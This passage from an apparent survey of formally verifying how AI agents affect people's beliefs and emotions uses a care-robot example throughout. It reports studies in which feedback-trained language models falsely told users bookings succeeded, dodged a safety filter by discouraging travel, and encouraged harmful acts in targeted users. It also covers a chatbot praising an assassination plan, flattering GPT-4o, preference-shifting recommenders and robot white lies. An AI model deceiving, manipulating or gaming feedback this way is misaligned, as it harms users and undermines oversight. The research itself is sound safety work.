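| Three to six emotions | | Anger, regret, disgust, shame, guilt |
| Only itself | Dislike, regret, fear, sadness, surprise | |
| None, not even itself | Anger, frustration, shame | Hope, relief, dislike, fear, distress, surprise |

When the solver finds a plan, this shows only that one permitted trajectory exists. A negative result is stronger. If the solver finds no plan from joy to anger, then no permitted sequence of six steps leads there. The last row therefore gives guarantees, but only under the program's rules and for plans of that length.

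One of these results depends on an inconsistency in the test data. In the published samples, relief has high need consistency as a starting point, which makes it identical to joy, but undecided need consistency as a goal. The solver can therefore find a utilitarian plan from relief to joy, even though relief counts as unreachable from every emotion, including itself.

Brännström and Nieves also counted which appraisals the plans changed at each step. Under hedonic rules, 80 per cent of plans changed control first, while under utilitarian rules 60 per cent changed accountability first. They interpret these figures as showing what each approach prioritises. But many plans are equally acceptable to the program, so the figures may partly reflect which plans the solver happened to return.

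The researchers take the fit between the reachable emotions and earlier research on emotion regulation as support for their rules. This support is weak because they wrote the rules to express that research. The fit suggests that the program does roughly what they intended, but it would be the same even if people reacted quite differently.

The tests also cover only 256 of the 11,664 possible pairs of start and goal states (the model has 108 states, and 108 × 108 = 11,664). At 0.012 seconds per check, testing every pair under both sets of rules would take less than five minutes.

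### A proof that fails in two ways

An invariant would be a stronger result, and Brännström and Nieves state one for each set of rules. The hedonic invariant is that need consistency never exceeds goal consistency, on the scale from low to undecided to high. They claim that if this is true at the start, the hedonic rules keep it true at every step. Their proof splits the possible steps into three cases, based on the person's need consistency before the step.

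In the first case, need is high. Three of the formal rules then apply:

```
need high  forbids to cause  goal low
need high  forbids to cause  goal undecided
need high  forbids to cause  goal high
```

Every state must give goal consistency one of these three values, so no next state is possible. The proof treats this as a contradiction that rules out a violation of the invariant, but the guarantee is empty because the rules exclude every next state, including those that would satisfy the invariant. The guarantee is also empty in the second case, where need is undecided, because three more rules forbid every value of goal consistency.

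Of the 16 named emotions, only distress, disgust and shame have low need consistency, so under the formal rules a person in any of the other 13 could not take any step. Of the 256 hedonic runs, 208 start from those 13 emotions and should have failed, but the program found ways to reach hope, joy and four other emotions from every starting point.

In the third case, need is low. The proof says that low need can't exceed any value of goal consistency, so the invariant holds. But this is about need before the step, and none of the formal hedonic rules stops need from rising during it. The following step is therefore legal:

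| | Need | Goal | Accountable | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: distress | low | low | environment | low |
| After: sadness | high | low | environment | low |

Suppose the robot tells Ana how dangerous it is to miss a dose but doesn't help her find the pills. If the model includes an action with this effect, need rises above goal and the invariant is false. The theorem, which is empty in the first two cases, is therefore wrong in this one.

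The utilitarian theorem fails too. Its invariant requires high need, high control, goal consistency no higher than need, and accountability with the person or the environment. But the formal rules permit a step from frustration to anger, which shifts accountability from the environment to someone else. For example, the robot might suggest to Ana that a visitor took her pills. The proof needs rules that prevent people from starting to blame someone else, but it cites rules that prevent those who already do from stopping.

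### Rules, constraints and plans that disagree

The program uses its own constraints instead of the formal rules, so the theorem's failure does not invalidate the test runs. Even if the theorem were true, it would not have covered those runs.

Brännström and Nieves print a sample of 16 hedonic runs, six of which produced a plan. Five of the six plans break the formal rules at their first step, because they start with undecided or high need. Only the plan from distress to relief obeys the rules throughout, because it keeps need low until the last step.

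The plan from frustration to joy also seems to break the printed constraints, one of which forbids high need immediately after low goal consistency. The plan lowers control, leaves it low for several steps, raises it to undecided and finally raises goal consistency from low to high. Need stays high throughout, and goal consistency stays low until that last change.

On a charitable reading, a constraint applies only when an action sets a value, not when the value persists, so the plan would be legal. But the solver should then also have found a plan from anger to frustration, which only requires shifting accountability to the environment and repeating that action. It reported that no such plan exists. No single reading of the printed constraints accounts for both results.

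### The guarantee that can be rescued

The comments in the hedonic program describe two restrictions that do imply the invariant:

```
A.  Need may rise only if goal is already high.
B.  Goal never falls.

Start: need ≤ goal

If need rises:         goal was high, and by B it is still high,
                       so new need ≤ new goal.

If need doesn't rise:  new need ≤ old need ≤ old goal ≤ new goal.
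```

The restrictions allow many steps, such as raising need from undecided to high in someone who already has high goal consistency, so this argument is not vacuous. Brännström and Nieves gave much the same argument in their earlier paper on emotion-aware planning, where goal consistency could change only to high. That proof starts with all four appraisals undecided, but the reasoning works for any starting state that satisfies the invariant.

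The same repair works for the utilitarian invariant, because once all its conditions hold, no change the program's constraints allow can break them. The condition on goal consistency is redundant, because no value can exceed a need that is already high.

Both guarantees are weak. The hedonic invariant holds in 72 of the 108 states, including distress, disgust, shame and guilt, so a person could go from one unpleasant emotion to another without violating it. The invariant also has to hold at the start, so the theorem doesn't cover anyone who is angry, frustrated, sad, afraid, regretful or feeling dislike, even though these are people a care robot would most need to help.

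The utilitarian invariant holds in only six states: frustration, guilt and four unnamed states. Applying it to Ana when she is frustrated guarantees that she will remain frustrated, feel guilty or enter one of the unnamed states.

A solver could have found the faults in the original theorems. Searching for a permitted step from each state would have shown that most states have none. Searching for a step that starts with need no higher than goal and ends with need above goal would have found the change from distress to sadness. Both searches are easy because there are at most 11,664 possible steps. Checking the rules directly in this way is safer than relying on a handwritten proof.

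### A conversation that passes the check

Researchers can also use verification to examine past interactions. Brännström and Nieves apply it to part of a conversation between a chatbot and a man whom a court later sentenced to nine years in prison over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He told the chatbot he believed killing her was his purpose. The chatbot called this wise, praised his training and said he could do it.

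The paper divides the excerpt into six moves, three by the man and three by the chatbot, and assigns each a type and an effect on the man's appraisals. For example, endorsing what he says lowers his appraisals of need and control from high to undecided. In the model, he starts out angry and moves through guilt, pride and hope to joy. The chatbot's three moves lead to pride, pride and joy.

By this analysis, all three of the chatbot's moves satisfy the hedonic invariant and violate the utilitarian one. Brännström and Nieves suggest that this pattern can help identify unsafe influence. A chatbot that agrees with whatever a person says would probably produce it, so it is a reasonable first warning sign. But the model has no fluent for what the man intends to do, so if he had been planning to visit his sister and the chatbot had encouraged him in the same way, the appraisals and the verdict would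 have been the same.

Conflicting rules affect the verdicts as well as the theorems. The paper reports that the man's first move violates the hedonic invariant and that the other five satisfy it. But need is no higher than goal after any of the six moves, while the formal rules forbid all six. The reported verdicts do match the program's restrictions. The program forbids high control just after goal consistency was low, and the man still has high control after his first move.

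### Verification pipelines

*Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) turns this kind of retrospective check into a general tool. The user supplies a list of rules and a trajectory with every state and action filled in. The program splits the trajectory into steps, tests each step against every rule, and reports which rules each step violates.

The list of rules and the trajectory are both finite, so the program always finishes, in time proportional to the number of rules times the length of the trajectory. Measurements with one rule and with eight roughly confirmed this. The program doesn't search for plans or examine what else might have happened, so a positive result means only that this record broke no rules.

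Mendez and Brännström illustrate the tool with the spread of misinformation. In the first version, a rule says that an informed person doesn't share a lie, so any record in which one does is invalid. In the second version, the states also include whether a person's actions agree with their beliefs, and the rule applies only when they do. A record in which an informed person shares a lie is now valid if it describes that person as emotionally conflicted.

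The example shows, as intended, that extra context can change a verdict. It also shows how much the verdict depends on information that nobody can observe. The person shares the same lie in both versions, and the verdict changes because the modeller has added an inner conflict and a rule that excuses it. Someone checking a care robot's records would be similarly tempted to explain away a bad result by revising their estimate of what Ana felt.

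Mendez and Brännström state that their test captures the meaning of C-MT's laws, but it is more lenient in three respects:

- In C-MT, a mental state that facilitates an action makes the person perform it unless something prevents this. The pipeline counts such a law as satisfied whether or not the person acts.
- The C-MT program assumes that values persist unless something changes them. The pipeline has no such test, so a record in which Ana's fear disappears for no reason can pass.
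- Some laws say that one fact always comes with another in the same state. The pipeline tests them only in the state before each step, so it never tests them in the final state.

The last omission matters because the final state is often the one of most interest. Suppose a law says that Ana is angry whenever she believes that the robot hid her pills. A record that ends with her believing this and feeling calm would pass. However, the pipeline correctly handles laws that forbid several fluents, unlike the C-MT translation.

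### Trust with a probability attached

The methods so far classify each step as permitted or forbidden. Probabilistic verification instead calculates how likely a property is to hold. Suppose each reminder has an 80 per cent chance of reaching Ana, independently of the others, and the designer requires at least a 95 per cent chance that she knows where her pills are. One reminder isn't enough, but two give 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent, so a robot that always gives two meets the requirement. If the true chance per reminder is 70 per cent, two give only 91 per cent, and the robot falls short of the requirement even though the proof was correct for the assumed 80 per cent.

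Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska introduced a logic for trust in 2017 and published an extended version with Maciej Olejnik in 2019. The logic combines statements about time and probability with statements about beliefs, goals and intentions. A designer can use it to ask whether one agent will eventually trust another, with at least a given probability, to complete a task. Unlike a single trust score, the logic distinguishes trust in an agent's competence from trust in its disposition, so it can express that Ana believes the robot can fetch her pills but doubts that it will.

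Simple trust games show what the logic is for. Suppose Alice can keep £10 or invest it with Bob, who will then either give her £20 or keep everything. If she believes Bob will share with probability *p*, her expected return from investing is £20 × *p*, so she expects to gain only if *p* is above one half. To verify a statement about her trust, a program has to work out how *p* changes as she learns about Bob's goals and intentions.

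The general verification problem for this logic is undecidable, as is the problem of determining whether a plan exists in epistemic planning. Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions that a program can solve, some of them efficiently. The designer also has to specify how each agent forms goals and intentions and what the agents initially expect of one another, which are the hardest things to learn about a real person.

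### Proofs about what the agent will do

A designer can avoid many assumptions about Ana by proving something about the robot instead. *Belief-desire-intention* programs, which store an agent's beliefs, goals and current plans explicitly, are well suited to this. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and co-authors developed a *model checker* for such programs, a tool that explores all the ways in which a system can run. For Ana's robot, a designer could use one to check this property:

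> Whenever the robot believes that it has moved the pills and that Ana doesn't know, it will eventually tell her.

The checker gives the program different combinations of inputs, such as "Ana is in the kitchen" or "Ana has asked a question", and examines what the program decides in each case, so it doesn't need a theory of Ana's mind. Fisher, Dennis and their co-authors argue that these decisions are the right thing to verify in an autonomous system, because a designer can guarantee that the system makes the right choice given what it believes, but not what effects its actions will have in an unpredictable world.

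Such a proof remains valid however Ana reacts, but it guarantees less, since the robot may tell her and still leave her frightened. The property will also hold if the robot says nothing because it mistakenly believes that she saw the move.

A model checker can handle only a limited number of cases. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 1,024 combinations at each step and more than a billion sequences over three steps. Model checkers reduce the number of cases by treating sequences that lead to the same state as one case, but designers still have to keep the number of inputs small.

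Some properties also depend on what people do. Brahms is a modelling language for simulating how people and machines work together. Each person in a Brahms model has beliefs, which may differ from the facts, along with rules for acting on those beliefs and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Richard Stocker, Dennis, Fisher and Clare Dixon translated Brahms models into the input language of Spin, a widely used model checker. The scenarios in this line of research include a digital nurse and a robot that helps someone at home.

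Such a model might let Ana take the pill at once, take it later or ignore it. The designer could then check that a carer always hears about a missed dose within an hour. The model needn't predict which option she will choose, because the checker tries them all. But the check is reliable only if the list of options is complete. If Ana hides the pill and says she has taken it, and the designer didn't include that option, the carer may never hear about the missed dose.

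The same approach could make guarantees about feelings more reliable. The designer could allow for an explanation to leave Ana relieved, angry or indifferent, rather than assume relief, and verify that the robot responds acceptably in each case. The designer could then no longer guarantee that she will feel relieved. If the model allowed an explanation to produce any of the 108 states, almost no guarantee about her emotions would hold.

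| Method | What it checks | Size of the examples | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MT | Whether a permitted plan exists, and whether an invariant survives every step | 108 mental states, plans of six steps | Actions change appraisals exactly as the laws state |
| Verification pipelines | Whether a recorded trajectory breaks a rule | Illustrations of a single step; longer generated records for timing, with up to eight rules | The record of mental states is correct |
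| Logic of trust | How probable it is that an agent comes to trust another | Small games | Goals, intentions and expectations follow the given rules |
| Model checking of agent programs | What the agent decides, given its beliefs | One or a few programs with a limited set of inputs | Very little, since the person appears only as a source of inputs |
| Brahms and Spin | Whether a team of people and machines does what it should | A few people and machines | People do only what the model lists |

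### When Ana does something impossible

A robot can check some of these assumptions while it works. Suppose its model contains the C-MT law that Ana searches the flat whenever her sense of control is high. The robot says something that should raise her sense of control, and nothing in the model would stop her from searching, but she sits down. No trajectory the model permits matches what happened, so either the remark didn't have the expected effect or the law is wrong about her. In either case the proof no longer applies, and the robot should abandon its plan and ask her what is the matter. The pipeline of Mendez and Brännström would not detect this mismatch, because it accepts a law about facilitated actions whatever the person does.

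The robot can get such a warning only from mistakes that show in Ana's behaviour. If the remark frightens her and she searches the flat in a panic, the robot sees the search its model predicted and carries on.

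## Whether an agent should aim to change a person's mind

Even a perfect model of Ana would only let the robot predict how its actions will affect her beliefs and feelings. Designers must still decide which of these effects the robot should aim for, and they have taken three positions on this.

Some planning agents have the goal of changing a person's mental state. People pay therapists, teachers and coaches to change what they believe, feel and want, and a therapy program that changed none of these would be useless. Stating the goal also lets users inspect it. If the program's goal is "Ana intends to exercise", Ana can read it and object. In motivational interviewing, the goal can come from the client's own values.

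Others treat mental effects only as a limit. The robot has some other task, such as keeping the flat tidy, and its planner discards any plan that would frighten Ana or leave her with a false belief, much as the "forbids to cause" rules of C-MT do. This requires less agreement, because people who disagree widely about what would be good for Ana can agree that a robot shouldn't terrify her.

The third position is that the agent should have no incentive to influence the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out how hard it would be to specify which preferences a user ought to have. If the designer gets this wrong, an agent that maximises its reward will push users towards the wrong preferences. They would rather train an agent that gains nothing by changing people's preferences.

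### Who chooses the goal

C-MT's hedonic and utilitarian rules can call for opposite plans for the same person, such as cheering Ana up or frustrating her before she rings the pharmacy. A solver can check a plan against either set of rules, but someone has to choose which set to use.

Ana is the obvious person to choose, but her wishes may change, and the agent may be what changes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up truly satisfied with a diet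 that would have horrified her at the start.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the version of a POMDP in which the agent can see the true state:

```
S     the possible states of the world
Θ     the person's possible cognitive states
      (preferences, beliefs, emotions)
A     the agent's actions
T     the probability that an action leads to a new state
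      of the world and a new cognitive state
R_θ   how a person in cognitive state θ evaluates each step
```

Ordinarily a single reward function evaluates every step. Here there is one for each cognitive state, so the designer has to decide which of them counts. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. As he is now, he rates this at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and a believer rates it at +100. If the system shows him three in a row, the totals are as follows, compared with 0 for showing him none:

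| Whose evaluation counts | Total | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert him |
| Bob's at the end | 3 × 100 = 300 | Convert him |
| Bob's at the start | 3 × −100 = −300 | Leave him alone |

The last row looks right only because Bob starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the same objective leads the system to maintain his belief, and to restore it if he begins to doubt.

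Relying on someone's original preferences can also harm them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy it makes him.

The numbers alone don't determine which evaluation should count. If the example used exercise classes that Ana dreads before the first one and loves afterwards, instead of conspiracy theories, the table would stay the same, but many people would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematical structure as their own example can make the influence seem desirable.

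"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each either encourages influence the person may not want or forbids too much. Making the agent short-sighted doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influence increases the agent's reward immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets attention now but loses trust later, so only an agent that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

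The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would rate it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. Telling Ana where her pills are would probably pass, since she is unlikely to become someone who prefers not to know. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. In such cases, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

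### Recommenders that shift what people like

An agent can change people's preferences even if its goal doesn't mention preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users who chose from a list of recommended items at each of ten steps.

Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and all the users' tastes started near 130 degrees. Users mostly chose items close to their taste, with some randomness. Their choices were more predictable if their taste lay near 80 degrees, and especially near 270. Tastes also drifted towards those that the recommended items could easily satisfy. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting users' tastes to a part of the circle where their choices were more predictable.

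One recommender maximised engagement at the current step, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction. Carroll and colleagues also trained a penalised version of each. It earned full reward only for items that would also have suited the user's initial taste and the taste the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call the natural shift. The table shows average total scores over 1,000 simulated interactions:

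| Recommender | Engagement | By initial taste | By natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement, with items that the same users would have found worthless before it changed their preferences. Training rewarded the penalised versions for the sum, so their good results on it are less informative than the loss of engagement. The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

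The natural shift is also a debatable standard, because nobody browses at random and a person's taste can change for the worse without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues offer it as a region where things are unlikely to go badly wrong, and do not claim that people ought to change this way.

### What a limit can miss

The penalty works as a soft limit, and like any limit on mental effects, it depends on predicting them. The figures in the table assume exact knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real designer would have to learn this from records of past behaviour, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on 7,500 such records. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, but it overestimated the totals of the bad ones. It predicted a total of 7.17 for one unpenalised recommender whose true total was 3.36, so a designer who rejected everything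 below 5 would have let it through.

A limit can also redirect influence instead of stopping it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

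The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling, since people who booked nothing had no error to report. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this discouragement, which is harder to recognise as manipulation than a false confirmation.

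In another task, users in therapy-like conversations said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Standard tests can easily miss such behaviour because it is rare. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2 per cent of such users scored no worse on tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data in some runs, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

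These results show what such training can produce but not how often it does, because the users were simulated and the models are small and old. There is also some evidence from real use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

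The agents in these cases had an incentive to change people's minds, even though no designer had decided to do so, because their reward depended on people's reactions.

### Taking the incentive away

Farquhar and colleagues call part of a state *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate action can easily do harm through it. They find incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the agent's action through a delicate variable to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable. In the case of Ana's pills, there are two paths:

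```
robot's action → Ana's belief       → Ana takes her pill → reward
robot's action → where the pills are → Ana takes her pill → reward
```

A *path-specific objective* gives the agent credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable. The program calculates it by replacing that variable with the value it would have had after a default action, such as doing nothing.

Suppose the pills are in the cabinet, Ana thinks they are in the drawer, and the designer treats her belief as delicate. For illustration, let the reward be 10 if she takes her pill on time, with a cost of 1 for speaking and 2 for moving the pills:

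| Plan | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tell her where they are | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Put them back in the drawer | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The path-specific objective removes the robot's incentive to inform Ana along with its incentive to deceive her. With the ordinary objective, the robot tells her that the pills have been moved. But the path-specific objective makes it plan as if she will go to the drawer whatever it says, so it puts the pills back instead. If the drawer were locked, it would say nothing and let her search.

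The designer could avoid this by treating Ana's values as delicate but not her beliefs about her pills. The third position still requires someone to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is a complicated ethical choice.

In their own example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent plans as if the person will stay put, and takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Planning this way stops the agent from using people as a means to its end, but gives it no reason to help them.

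The same indifference applies to feelings. Suppose the quickest plan is to clean the hall in the dark, which frightens Ana. If her fear is delicate, the program evaluates the plan as if she stayed calm, so her fear does not count against it. A limit on frightening her would rule the plan out, but the program would again have to predict her fear correctly. The limit would also give the robot a reason to keep her calm by any means the limit allows, including a soothing lie.

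An agent without the incentive is therefore safe only if its unintended effects are unlikely to be bad, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear arguments from many sources. Someone who lives alone and talks mostly to her robot has less of this protection.

One test of path-specific objectives used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

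In practice, experiments alone can't measure these path-specific effects over more than one step. Nobody can observe how Ana would act if the robot told her something but her belief stayed the same, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that ignoring influence doesn't always prevent it. If the assistant evaluates everything by Derek's original ambition, it gains nothing from changing his preferences, but it still makes him a poet, which changes them. They also point out that influence is sometimes the whole purpose of a system, as with educational assistants and therapy chatbots, and that removing the incentive to influence people would then remove the benefit.

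### Lies for a good cause

In model reconciliation, a planner corrects the user's false beliefs about the robot, and every correction has to be true. If the designer drops that requirement, the same search can produce lies. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that true corrections are easier to compute than lies, because there are far more false changes to search through.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescue team searching a building after an earthquake. One member takes a winding route because rubble blocks several passages, and a teammate asks why. A true explanation has to mention all the rubble. The member could instead justify the whole route in one sentence by falsely saying that one particular door is blocked.

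They asked 147 people online about this white lie and two other ways of influencing a teammate. One was to report falsely that an area had already been searched, so that the teammate would go elsewhere. The other was to block the teammate's path, forcing a detour through a locked door that the one blocking also needed to get through. About a third of the participants judged a human doing this to a human, a third judged a robot doing it to a human, and a third imagined themselves doing it to a robot.

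Opinion was split, with most people clearly for or clearly against. Approval was almost the same whether a human or a robot misled the human teammate. When the victim was a robot, approval was about ten percentage points higher overall, and around 60 per cent of people approved of the white lie. When participants learned that the teammate would find out, support for the white lie disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

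Sreedharan and colleagues cite research by Chakraborti and Kambhampati as evidence that lay people seem open to deceptive agents if the deception is sure to help the team. In the 2018 study, though, participants most clearly approved of deceiving a robot. The questions also stated that the deception would work. A real robot may be wrong about that, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people may judge it more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake.

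Whether people accept a robot's lie also depends on the kind of lie. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports on a study in which 498 people each read one of three stories. In one, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will soon be home. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a visitor, and in the third, a robot in a shop pretends to be in pain. Participants disapproved most of the secret filming and least of the lie to the woman with Alzheimer's. However, they were judging stories about other people and had not been lied to themselves.

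*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) raises a case closer to health coaching, in which a personal assistant tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily. Chakraborti and Kambhampati find that the comparison with doctors, who have long withheld bad news and prescribed placebos for their patients' good, justifies such lies less well than it seems to. Support for deceiving patients has fallen considerably over time. Patients also know what role a doctor plays and expect to regain their independence when treatment ends, whereas people have no such understanding with a machine.

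Another weakness of placebos is that they work only while the patient trusts the doctor, and that trust erodes once people know that doctors deceive. The same applies to robots that lie. If Ana discovers that her robot lies to her about food, she has less reason to believe it when it says that her pills are in the cabinet. The planner would have to count this loss of trust against every lie, including those it predicts she will never discover.

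### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI systems. The main provision applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
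- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second provision bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique. A care robot for someone with dementia could therefore fall under this provision even if everything the robot said was true.

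The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects the person's autonomy. In its view, the bans can apply even if the provider did not intend the manipulation. A system may have picked it up from its training data, or learned to game human feedback, as the models of Williams and colleagues did.

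Two of the Commission's examples concern health coaching. A wellbeing chatbot would break the law if it exploited users' vulnerabilities and got them to exercise to the point of a heart attack, even if its provider only meant to promote a healthy lifestyle. A therapeutic chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would not break the law, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

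The second example shows that Article 5 allows an agent to try to change a person's mind, even with some hidden techniques, as long as significant harm is unlikely. It would almost certainly allow the assistant that recommended tennis to Ana without mentioning the cost, and a robot that told her a harmless lie about who moved her pills. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection, may be stricter.

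Article 5 therefore works as a limit, and like any other limit on mental effects, it is difficult to enforce because someone has to establish what Ana would have decided without the system's influence.
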